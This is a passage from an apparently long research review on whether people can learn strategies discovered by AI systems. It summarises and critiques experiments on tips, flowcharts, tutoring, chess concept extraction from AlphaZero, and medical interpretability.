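In a large population, this settles at about 42%. With five candidates to choose from, a strategy can survive if more than one in five of the people who watch it learn it. A population of eight can still lose it by chance, as six of the populations in the 2026 experiment did.

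Brinkmann and colleagues explored the same process in a more detailed simulation, with 20 generations of 20 agents. Each human agent made ten attempts to find a strategy and aimed for the better one only 1% of the time, or an average of 0.1 useful attempts. The five machine agents in the first generation each made between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts. They lacked the human bias, so half of their attempts were useful, and even the least active machine made 5,000 times as many useful attempts as a human agent.

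Later agents chose whom to learn from based on the demonstrators' scores. Ten demonstrations of the better strategy earned a total of 10 points on average, and ten of the myopic strategy earned 5. The simulation added random noise to these totals, and a parameter, τ, set how strongly the difference between them affected learners' choices. Under the usual formula for such choices, a learner choosing between demonstrators who scored 10 and 5 picks the better one 99% of the time when τ is 1, but only 62% of the time when τ is 10.

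Strategies that were hard to pass on died out in the simulation, and raising τ or the noise made this worse. In an earlier version of the model, which Brinkmann and colleagues replaced in the published paper, machine-discovered strategies almost never lasted when learners chose demonstrators at random. The simulations show that a learnable strategy can still disappear if its results are too noisy for learners to tell that it is better. A doctor, for instance, might need to treat hundreds of patients to see that one way of choosing treatments is slightly better than another. The simulations cannot show how real people behave, because the researchers wrote the rules of learning into them.

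### Noticing which steps matter

A learner who knows that a demonstrator is good may still copy the wrong part of their behavior. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested whether explanations could direct people's attention. Participants played a game alone, spent time with an expert AI player, then played alone again. The AI was equally skilled for everyone, but the explanations of its moves differed.

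The first game was Connect 4, in which players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row. Among 75 participants, those who got reasons such as "provides center dominance" improved more than those who got no explanation, only the name of the move, or only the numerical values the AI gave to every possible move.

In the second game, Lunar Lander, players fire a spacecraft's engines many times to land it safely. A full list of reasons for each move did not work as well here, because it hid the reasons that mattered. Among 105 participants, explanations led to significant gains over the groups without reasons only when they left out reasons of no immediate importance and combined repeated moves into one instruction, such as alternating two engines to reduce the tilt.

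Each group had only about 15 people, and they took the test straight after the lesson. The explanations also named many of the things the researchers gave points for, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what earned points.

*SCOUT* (2020) isolated the effect of attention more cleanly, though its task was telling bird species apart rather than choosing actions. It describes a method that finds the parts of a photograph that distinguish one species from another. When the learning materials lit up only those parts, people later identified 95% of birds correctly without any highlighting. Their accuracy was 77% when the whole photograph was lit and 60% when the highlights were random, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two species. Random highlights were worse than none because they hid the useful parts of the picture.

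The cover-letter experiment compared seeing an AI solution with practising, Das and colleagues varied the explanations of an AI player's moves, and Thompson and colleagues varied the visibility of scores among human demonstrators. None of these studies varied just one feature while people watched an AI system use a strategy they would rarely find themselves, and such an experiment may not exist yet. Researchers could run one with the reward network by hiding the scores, or leaving out the practice, and keeping everything else the same.

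## Can AI strategies be taught through tips, rules and tutoring?

People can learn parts of an AI system's strategy from a short tip, a written rule or a tutor that corrects them. The best results so far come from strategies that fit into a sentence or two. A trained system does not store the rule behind its moves in words, so researchers or their programs look for the rule before teaching it. A learner who only watches demonstrations has to work it out alone.

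An AI system's strategy is a way of choosing an action in each situation. A neural network calculates the choice from its weights, while a table of values lists what every action is worth in every situation. Neither is useful as a lesson. In one of the planning games described below, the player's knowledge can be in more than 16 million possible states, and a full table would need entries for all of them. Researchers therefore look for a short description that leads to the same choice in most of the situations that matter. The description leaves out rare exceptions, often the timing, and usually the reasons.

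### The most useful single tip

*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) presents a method that looks for the one tip that would most improve people's performance. The method was tested on a game in which the player manages a virtual kitchen, whose workers differ in speed, and has to serve four burgers as quickly as possible. Each burger has to be chopped, cooked and plated, in that order.

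| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

With all three workers, the best possible time is 20 steps. When the chef leaves, it is 34 steps, which requires the server, who is the slowest cook, to cook two of the four burgers.

To find a tip for the kitchen without a chef, the researchers first recorded 172 people playing with no advice. They trained a neural network to play well by trial and error, and used a second model to estimate Q-values, which have the same meaning here as in the reward network. Each step costs one point, so the Q-value of a move is minus the number of steps that remain if the player makes that move and then plays perfectly. A program then scored every candidate tip on the recorded games:

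estimated gain = average over games of Σ [Q(s, a_tip) − Q(s, a_player)]

Here s is a situation that came up in a game, a_player is what the player did, and a_tip is what the player would have done by following the tip. The two actions are the same wherever the tip does not apply. In an invented example, giving a burger to the sous-chef left the player with 20 more steps of perfect play, and giving it to the server would have left 18, so the tip gains two points in that situation.

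The formula assumes that players would reach roughly the same situations with or without the tip. Because it uses Q-values, it also assumes that they would play perfectly after following the tip, which real players don't do.

The program's original rules specified which worker should do which job on which burger. These were too complicated for people to absorb, so the researchers merged them into counts, such as how many burgers a worker should cook. They also tried giving people several tips at once. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants in the pilots could not put such combinations into practice.

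The winning tip was "Server should cook twice". It covers one of the eight rules the researchers need to summarise the best way to play without the chef.

In the main experiment, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full kitchen and then four identical rounds without the chef. For those four rounds, the researchers randomly gave each person either no tip or one of three tips. The first tip came from the algorithm. The second, "Server should cook once", was the one earlier players had voted most helpful. The third, "Sous-chef should plate twice", came from a simpler program that picked out common actions in expert play regardless of how much they mattered. The average times below come from Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

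| Tip | Average steps, first round without chef | Average steps, last round | Perfect play in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 37.8 | Under 1% |
| Algorithm's | 38.2 | 37.1 | 19% |
| Earlier players' | 38.3 | 37.6 | Under 1% |
| Simpler program's | 38.7 | 38.4 | Under 1% |

Almost nobody found the best strategy without the algorithm's tip, even after four attempts, so it counts as a machine-discovered strategy. With the tip, about one person in five played it perfectly. The tip saved players about 0.7 steps on average, much less than the 1.8 steps it was estimated to save if they adopted it, and many did not.

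The tip for the full kitchen, "Chef should never plate", made less difference because so many people could find the strategy themselves. In a separate experiment with 1,317 people, 35% of those who saw the tip played the last round perfectly, compared with 24% of those who had no tip.

About half of the people who started the version without the chef are missing from these results. Some did not finish, and the researchers excluded others for reasons such as failing an attention check or taking too long. The results may therefore not hold for less careful or less able players.

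### Following a tip and going beyond it

People followed the earlier players' tip more often than the algorithm's, although the players' tip was wrong. They had just spent two rounds learning that the server should never cook, so the players' tip to have the server cook once was easier to accept than the algorithm's tip to have it cook twice. One player wrote of the algorithm's tip, "I did not listen to it at first because I didn't believe" it would help. Compliance with the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds as people tried it.

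Participants did not know where the tips came from, so distrust of machines cannot explain the early reluctance. In a small follow-up with 90 people, telling them that the tip came from an AI algorithm made no significant difference.

Players given the algorithm's tip also became more likely to have the server chop only once and the sous-chef plate twice, which are parts of the best strategy that the tip doesn't mention. But players told to have the sous-chef plate twice did not discover that the server should cook twice, and they ended up slower than players with no tip. Cooking is the bottleneck, and a player who fixes it can work out much of the rest by experimenting, whereas plating comes late in the game, when there is little left to change.

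Getting people to follow the tip did little to improve their performance. In another experiment with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some participants to follow the tip during the first two rounds without the chef, told others that successful players had followed it, and did both with a third group. All three measures raised compliance, and the effect lasted into the final round, after the measures had stopped. Payment alone had the largest effect, raising compliance by 18%, but it improved the average time by only 0.4 steps. Payment combined with the social message raised compliance by 13% and had almost no effect on the time. This is probably because a person who lets the server cook twice but does not adjust the rest of the plan gains little.

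The tip stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment does not show whether people would have remembered it. The last four rounds were also identical, so the experiment did not test transfer. The best evidence of learning is that players picked up the parts of the strategy that the tip left out, which they could not have read off the screen.

### Turning a computed strategy into a flowchart

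A single tip works only if the learner can fill in the rest. Falk Lieder's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has instead tried to convey complete strategies. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) presents AI-Interpret, a program that turns a computed strategy into a short set of yes-or-no questions.

They tested it on a game in which the player guides a monkey up a tree along one of six paths. The monkey can gain or lose points at 12 places, whose values are all hidden at first. The player can click on a place to reveal its value, losing one point per click, and then chooses a path. The strategy is therefore a way of planning the path by deciding which places to reveal, in what order, and when to stop.

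The researchers calculated the best planning strategy exactly and recorded the clicks it made. AI-Interpret then described each click using a vocabulary of 14,206 yes-or-no statements, such as whether the place was among the highest ones still hidden. It grouped similar clicks and searched for a short logical formula that matched them. The formula had to score at least 70% as many points as the original strategy and be at most five questions deep. If no formula met both conditions, the program dropped the group of clicks that was hardest to describe and tried again. The researchers then translated the formula by hand into a flowchart in everyday English.

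The result is short because it leaves out the awkward cases, and the game's scoring shows exactly how much this lowers the score. The researchers used three versions of the game, which differed in where the large gains and losses were.

| Where the large values are | Best strategy's average score | Flowchart's average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the path | 39.97 | 39.17 | 2% |
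| At the start of the path | 30.14 | 28.47 | 6% |
| Spread evenly | 9.33 | 7.03 | 25% |

In the first version, the flowchart amounts to checking the ends of the paths until you find the largest prize, 48 points, and then going to it. In the second, it amounts to checking the first places and then moving. When the values are spread evenly, the best next click depends on everything the player has already seen. The flowchart for this case is longer, and following it still loses a quarter of the points.

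People then played each version with or without the flowchart. In the first version, a typical player's clicks matched the flowchart 74% of the time when it was displayed and 47% when it was not. The median score rose from 33.3 to 36.8. In the second version, people also followed the flowchart, but their scores did not improve significantly. In the third, the median score rose from 4.0 to 6.2. Sessions for the third version lasted 51 minutes on average, compared with about 10 minutes for the first.

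The comparison was not an entirely fair test of understanding, because Skirzyński and colleagues paid the flowchart groups for following the flowchart and the other groups for scoring points. Some of the difference in agreement may come from the payment. The flowchart groups could also see the flowchart during the test, so these experiments show that people could use the rule but not whether they had learned it.

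A flowchart can be tedious to follow because the player must go through its questions for every possible click. In *Boosting Human Decision-Making with AI-Generated Decision Aids* (2022), Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues therefore converted the formulas into step-by-step instructions in plain language. People understood these more easily than the flowcharts, and the instructions improved their decisions in two more realistic tasks, planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage. A list of steps is probably easier to remember than a branching chart, but the improvement was again in decisions people made while using the instructions.

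### A tutor that corrects how people plan

The same group took the help away in a study of an automated tutor. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a similar game, with a spider in a web instead of the monkey and the largest gains and losses again at the ends of the paths.

The tutor gives feedback on each click as well as on the decision to stop clicking and move. It uses a table of Q-values for these planning steps, where Q(b, c) is the expected final result of taking step c when the player knows b. The cost of a poor step is

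loss = (highest Q-value available) − Q(b, c)

After a poor step, the tutor highlights the places the player should have clicked and freezes the game for 2 + k × loss seconds, where k is a constant. The researchers set k so that moving without planning delayed the player by 42 seconds. The player never sees the table or a statement of the strategy, and has to infer it from the corrections.

Participants practised on 10 rounds and then took a test with no feedback. One comparison group practised without feedback. Another got feedback only on their first move, such as being told they should have gone left. On the scale below, 0 is the expected score for choosing a path at random and 100 is the best strategy's score or a close approximation of it.

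| Test, without the tutor | Trained on planning steps | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, straight after | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Larger game, straight after | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Larger game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Version with evenly spread values | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Feedback on moves gave people the answer to a single case, and it worked no better than no feedback in the first three tests. Feedback on planning taught people to look at the ends of the paths first, which they did in 97.7% of rounds in the first test. Callaway and colleagues found that this change accounted for all of the improvement in participants' scores.

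The larger game had five moves instead of three, a higher price for information, and a different story, in which players flew between airports. The advantage in this game a day later is the strongest evidence so far that people can retain strategies discovered by AI, because participants used the strategy unaided on problems unlike the ones they had practised. About 16% of participants did not return for the second day, but the proportion was similar in all three groups.

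However, people often find this strategy without the tutor. Participants who practised without feedback started at the ends of the paths in 66.1% of rounds, so the tutor mostly made people use the strategy more consistently.

The version with evenly spread values is closer to a real machine discovery. Only 0.6% of people who practised without feedback used a planning method resembling the best one, compared with 16.8% of those who trained with the tutor. More than four in five of the tutored group still did not use it. The researchers tested this strategy only straight after practice and in the same game, so we don't know whether those who learned it would have kept it.

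Transfer weakened as the new task became less familiar. In the road-trip task, people typed city names into a search engine to find a cheap route that ended at an airport. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so it made sense to check those first. People trained by the tutor did so in 46.3% of rounds, compared with 39.4% for those who had practised without it, although nearly all the tutored people had used the equivalent strategy by the end of training. They scored better than people who had received no feedback, but not significantly better than people who had received feedback on their moves. This was despite questions after training that encouraged everyone to think about how the lesson might apply to a road trip.

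People may also use a strategy they were taught in situations it does not suit. In a further experiment, participants who had learned the strategy but not when to use it kept applying it in an environment where it was not especially effective.

Another experiment, with 417 people, separated the two parts of the feedback. People who got both the highlighted places and the delays scored 87.5 on the later test, compared with 75.8 for people with no feedback. People who got only the delays scored 77.7, and those who got only the highlighted places scored 71.8. Neither score was significantly different from the score with no feedback. In the group without delays, the highlighted places appeared for only one second, so those participants may not have had time to take them in. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people ignore correct advice unless their mistakes are penalized.

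### Learning from a conversation with a language model

Unlike these methods, a language model can explain a solution in words and answer questions about it. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested how much people learn from such a conversation. The 118 participants first worked out an approach to a problem with a model, then had to carry out the solution alone.

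Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks generally led to better results for the people who worked with them, but some models helped people clearly more or less than their scores would predict. The researchers concluded that developers need to work separately on models' ability to pass on knowledge.

This is a test of unaided performance but not of transfer, because people worked alone only on the problem they had just discussed.

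The kitchen experiment helps explain why a more capable model need not be a better teacher. The algorithm's tip and the simpler program's tip were both correct and came from the same expert strategy, but the algorithm's tip helped people while the other slowed them down. The algorithm's tip helped because the researchers had used records of human play to find where people were losing the most time. Greater skill at the game would not have provided that information.

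A better strategy can also be harder to teach. It may depend on distinctions that a short description has to leave out, as in the planning game with evenly spread values, or it may contradict what the learner has just learned from experience. The earlier players' advice was worse than the algorithm's, but more people followed it. If a stronger model recommends stranger solutions and explains them no better, its users could learn less from it than from a weaker model.

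### How much each method can carry

The methods place different demands on the learner's memory, which helps to explain how complex a strategy each has managed to convey.

| Method | What the learner must remember | Complexity shown so far | Test without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tip | One sentence, plus whatever the learner works out | One of eight rules; 19% found the rest | None |
| Flowchart or instructions | Nothing while it is in view; otherwise every question or step | A short rule that loses 2% to 25% of the points | None |
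| Planning tutor | A habit of where to look and when to stop | A simple strategy for nearly everyone, a harder one for about 17% | Straight after, and a day later for the simple strategy |
| Conversation with a model | A plan for the problem at hand | Whatever the model can explain and the person can carry out | Same problem, straight after |

A flowchart can convey the most detail with the least effort from the learner, but mainly because the learner doesn't have to memorize it. That may be good enough for an overseer who will have the chart at hand. A tip is easy to remember, but it only works if the learner has time and a safe place to experiment. The tutor takes more practice, and it is the only one of these methods with evidence that people retained the strategy the next day.

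Training might combine rules and tutoring by starting with a written rule, adding feedback on each step and gradually removing both. Callaway and colleagues similarly propose that the tutor also describe the strategy and explain its corrections. Another approach is to vary the help according to the situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes one such system, which made people's decisions with AI more accurate and showed some potential for improving their own skill.

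The tip, flowchart and tutor all depend on a good estimate of what every action is worth, and the researchers chose games in which they could calculate the best strategy. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that realistic problems will often be much larger and that the structure of these problems is only partly known. A program could then turn a mistaken estimate into a clear, memorable rule, and the learner couldn't easily tell that the rule was wrong.

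## Can experts learn ideas hidden inside a superhuman system?

Four of the world's best chess players chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often after studying some of its solutions, but the experiment was too small to show how much they had learned. Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from inside the program, kept those that seemed new and useful, and taught them through puzzles. The researchers who used planning games worked from a known best strategy, which Schut and colleagues could not do because nobody can calculate perfect play in chess.

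They looked for M − H, the knowledge that only machines have. They argue that most research on interpreting AI systems stays within M ∩ H, the knowledge that machines and humans share, because it looks for ideas people already have.

### Familiar ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. The network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The search uses these outputs to explore continuations before the program moves. The network processes the position through about 20 layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers called activations.

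McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in these activations, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They labelled positions from human games and trained a "linear probe", a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe gives the right answer on new positions, the network holds that information in a form that is easy to extract. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a position lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

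The probes found many human concepts, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Many of these concepts were barely detectable until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. But a probe needs labels, so it can only find ideas that somebody has already described.

Schut and colleagues first checked whether AlphaZero's games were likely to contain ideas unfamiliar to humans. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games had 8,269, about 5% more than the 7,857 in the human games. The counts for the raw positions were nearly equal, at 728 and 730. AlphaZero's games therefore seem to contain patterns that human games lack. But an extra direction may not be a useful idea, so the researchers still had to find and test individual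 concepts.

### Finding the idea behind a plan

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, which is a list of weights like those in a probe. Instead of human labels, they used AlphaZero's search. For any position, the search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several worse ones. If AlphaZero prefers a sequence because of some idea, that idea should be more strongly present along it than along the others. The researchers therefore solved this problem:

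minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here v is the concept vector, a list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the lists of activations after t moves of the preferred sequence and a worse one. T is the number of moves compared. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, and ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring minus signs. The method looks for the simplest direction in which the preferred sequence scores at least as high as the worse one at every step. Keeping the total small pushes most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The problem is also convex, so any solution that is at least as good as all nearby ones is also the best overall.

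A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to rule that out, for instance by requiring a minimum gap between the two sides. In an invented example, the required gap is 0.5 and the layer has only three activations (the real layer 19 has 16,384). They are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the preferred sequence and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 on the worse one. A weight of 1 on the first activation produces the gap. The third would need a weight of −5, so the method selects the first.

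Many vectors can satisfy a single comparison, so the researchers also compared the preferred sequence with worse ones that split off from it at later moves. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality, because the preferred sequence should then contain less of the concept. They ignored pairs of sequences that AlphaZero rated about equally.

They also restricted the search to ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. They used only positions where its choice of best move differed from that of a version rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale of playing strength. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% of the points in a match.

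### Testing whether an idea is teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors described familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues ran a teachability test, which checks whether a concept taken from one AI system improves another that lacks it.

For each concept, the researchers collected "prototypes", other positions where the same vector fits AlphaZero's preferred plan. In one published prototype, White's strongest pieces are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and gives the opponent time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. As in the reward network, the first step looks like a mistake, but a chess player gets no points a few moves later to show that it was right.

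The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. The researchers chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

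The student learned faster from the prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on new ones as versions of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. It also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions did. The prototypes may have been good general chess lessons, which makes it harder to credit the gain to one concept.

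The requirement for a student that did not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then applied a novelty filter to the rest:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Each error measures how poorly the main directions in one set of games reconstruct a concept vector. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both stages.

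"New" here means poorly represented in a sample of grandmasters' games. Players may know an idea but rarely use it, perhaps because they think it is bad. The filter also uses AlphaZero's own network to measure human games, and that network may miss distinctions that people make.

The teachability test has a similar limitation, because the student was an earlier version of its teacher. An idea that moves easily between two such systems may still be useless to a person. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught a language model new words for concepts and then had it explain them. Some explanations looked odd or irrelevant to people, yet they reliably produced the right behaviour when the researchers used them in place of the new word.

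### The grandmasters' results

Four grandmasters took part in the test of whether people could learn the chess concepts. The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four had held a world title of some kind by the time the final paper appeared.

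Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, the players tried to solve the puzzles unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the alternatives from its search. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The players had a fixed amount of time to absorb the concepts, and the researchers suggest that unlimited time might have produced deeper insights.

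The players received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. Schut and colleagues left out explanations because a badly written one could have interfered with learning. Chess players are also used to learning from sets of puzzles on one theme, though they normally know the theme.

The 2023 version gives the scores as percentages, and the published paper adds the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles | Extra puzzles solved |
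|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The last grandmaster's final score differs between the two versions. The 2023 version gives 44%, which implies 7 of 16 puzzles. The published paper gives 7 of 15 but still reports an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits a total of 16. The most likely explanation is a misprint or a puzzle that the researchers dropped. Either way, this player solved only one more puzzle than before.

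All four players improved, and the total number of puzzles they solved nearly doubled. They solved only about a quarter of the puzzles at first, which suggests that the skill was not already common among elite players. The third phase also tested modest transfer, because the players had to find moves in positions they had not studied.

The individual gains are hard to interpret because the numbers are small, and a gain of one or two puzzles could easily be luck. The first grandmaster's gain is the most convincing. If that player had learned nothing and all 24 puzzles had been equally hard, the chance of all five successes falling in the second set would have been about 2%.

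Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, looks too small. The 13 changes must be whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below, and the smallest standard error such numbers can give is about 0.32.

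With that figure, the gain could still be significant, but the evidence would be much weaker than it appears from the published numbers. A simpler calculation counts only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time.

### What one of the concepts looked like

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on a concept at first and two of four new ones afterwards. The concept was roughly to use small threats to create weaknesses that matter much later, while improving the position of one's pieces.

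In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward first, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then goes back to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's new position leaves Black's king slightly less safe.

The benefit appears several moves later in one possible continuation, where White gives up its queen, normally worth nine points, for two pieces worth six and still has the better game. If the opponent's pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the later pawn advance "not natural".

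Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the players, as did the long delay before it paid off. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players make strong assumptions about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero relies less on the usual value of pieces and switches more readily between parts of the board.

Even the researchers found this concept hard to state. They linked it to the named ideas of gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what its puzzles have in common. A player could therefore have improved without learning the single idea that the vector was supposed to represent.

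The lack of gains on five concepts is also hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that people cannot learn them. Each player had only four puzzles per concept in each phase, so one unusually hard puzzle could hide learning. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that at least one puzzle was poor. They also mention overthinking as a possible cause of lower scores.

### Other explanations for the improvement

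The players might have improved without learning any of the chosen concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could have noticed that the natural move was usually wrong and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that elite players are less likely to improve this way because they routinely look for hidden ideas.

That argument is not very reassuring, because these players looked for hidden ideas in the first phase and still got only 13 correct answers out of 52. The best check would have been a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The study included a comparison of this kind only for the AI student. A second control group could have done the puzzles without seeing any solutions, to measure the effect of practice alone.

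Using different puzzles before and after is less of a problem. It kept players from remembering answers, and the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so neither set was harder by design. But with so few puzzles, one set could still have been easier by chance.

The players may also have known the ideas already but been unable to calculate well enough to trust them. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post, uses the bishop puzzle to make this point. A strong player may well consider provoking the pawn, then reject the move because they miss the queen sacrifice several moves later. On this view, AlphaZero calculates better, and that alone can explain why a grandmaster missed the move. The players might then have improved because they became more willing to trust a certain kind of move. That would be useful, but it is a smaller change than learning a new idea,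 and it could mislead them in positions where such moves fail.

The scoring adds some uncertainty because a correct answer meant agreeing with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its choice is usually a good standard, but a grandmaster could have received no credit for a different move that was nearly as good. A player could also have chosen AlphaZero's move for another reason. In written comments, the players often appreciated AlphaZero's plans, but the researchers have not released each player's answers, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't compare the players' reasoning with their scores.

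The researchers did not test the players again after a delay, so the study provides no evidence of retention. They also did not examine whether the players used the concepts in their own games or could teach them to others.

Schut and colleagues write that their study "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that statistical conclusions require a larger one. They also call it a "preliminary human study" in a summary for their research group's website. The study is valuable mainly for showing that researchers can derive a lesson for people from a network's activations without knowing in advance what the lesson will be.

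### Extending the approach beyond chess

Researchers have since extracted ideas from medical AI systems, but they have not tested whether doctors can learn to use them. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined a system that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the system relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, although the researchers had expected it to rely mostly on chemical marks on the DNA.

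They then built a much simpler model that used only fragment lengths. Given one patient and one healthy person from a separate group, it would rank the patient as more likely to have the disease about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar models based on chemical marks or cell types reached only about 55%. The separate group had 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the 78% figure is wide, from 56% to 95%. Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease itself.

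The finding that fragment lengths may help to detect Alzheimer's is easier to pass on than AlphaZero's concepts because it fits in a sentence. It gives scientists a hypothesis to investigate, but a doctor could not apply it just by looking at a patient, and the simple model still does the calculation.

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, comes closer to something that experts might learn to see. The researchers analysed AI models' representations of abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients, and found 397 concepts that predicted later disease. Many matched known warning signs, such as cirrhosis before liver cancer. Of the 4,463 links they found between concepts and diseases at the first hospital site, 74% held up at a second institution.

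Nearly half of the high-risk concepts from the scans did not appear consistently in the radiologists' reports. These are the best candidates for knowledge in M − H, but their absence from the reports is weak evidence that radiologists cannot see them, since radiologists may see them and consider them unimportant. Holland and colleagues tested whether the concepts predicted disease but did not try to teach them to radiologists. In a version of the chess experiment, radiologists could study scans with and without one of these features, then try to identify it in new patients.

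Success in chess may not carry over to fields where people lack the necessary basic concepts. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) contrasts chess with mathematics. A strong chess player builds up concepts over hundreds or thousands of games, and these are usually enough to understand any one position, but a single mathematical problem can require a concept that does not exist yet.

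A classic example is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Trying out placements gives little insight. It becomes obvious that they can't once somebody notices that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour. That idea is easy to learn once stated, but a set of failed placements would be a poor way to teach it.

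Some researchers therefore want to name machine concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that a new word lets people discuss an idea briefly and discourages them from assuming it matches one they already have. The grandmasters had no such words, so they could not easily have told another player which concept a puzzle involved.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a conversational tutor to the chess method from the AlphaZero study, which Been Kim also worked on. The tutor would work out what a player already understands, introduce a named concept, set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answer questions. This would address two weaknesses of the original lesson, in which players all got the same kind of material and couldn't ask why another move failed.

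Kim and colleagues proposed this approach but did not test it on players. They note that it depends on a cooperative model, so it may be unsuitable for high-stakes safety work where the model might be deceptive. A player can check a chess tutor's advice by playing out the moves, but a learner in another field may have no comparable way to check.

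## Did professional Go and chess players learn from superhuman programs or memorise them?

Professional Go players seem to have done both. Their opening play improved quickly once they could train with superhuman programs, and much of that improvement probably came from memorising sequences. Researchers found no improvement up to 2020 in the middle game, where memory helps less. Elite chess players improved gradually over decades, with no jump when the newest programs appeared.

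This evidence comes from game records, which cover millions of moves by people who had years to study and strong reasons to learn. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, by contrast, had only a short lesson. Tournament rules ban the programs during play, so the records measure unaided performance. They are weaker evidence of retention, because professionals keep training with the programs.

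### Scoring a move by the chance of winning

A Go program can estimate each player's chance of winning from any position. Researchers score a human move by comparing two of these estimates:

loss = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

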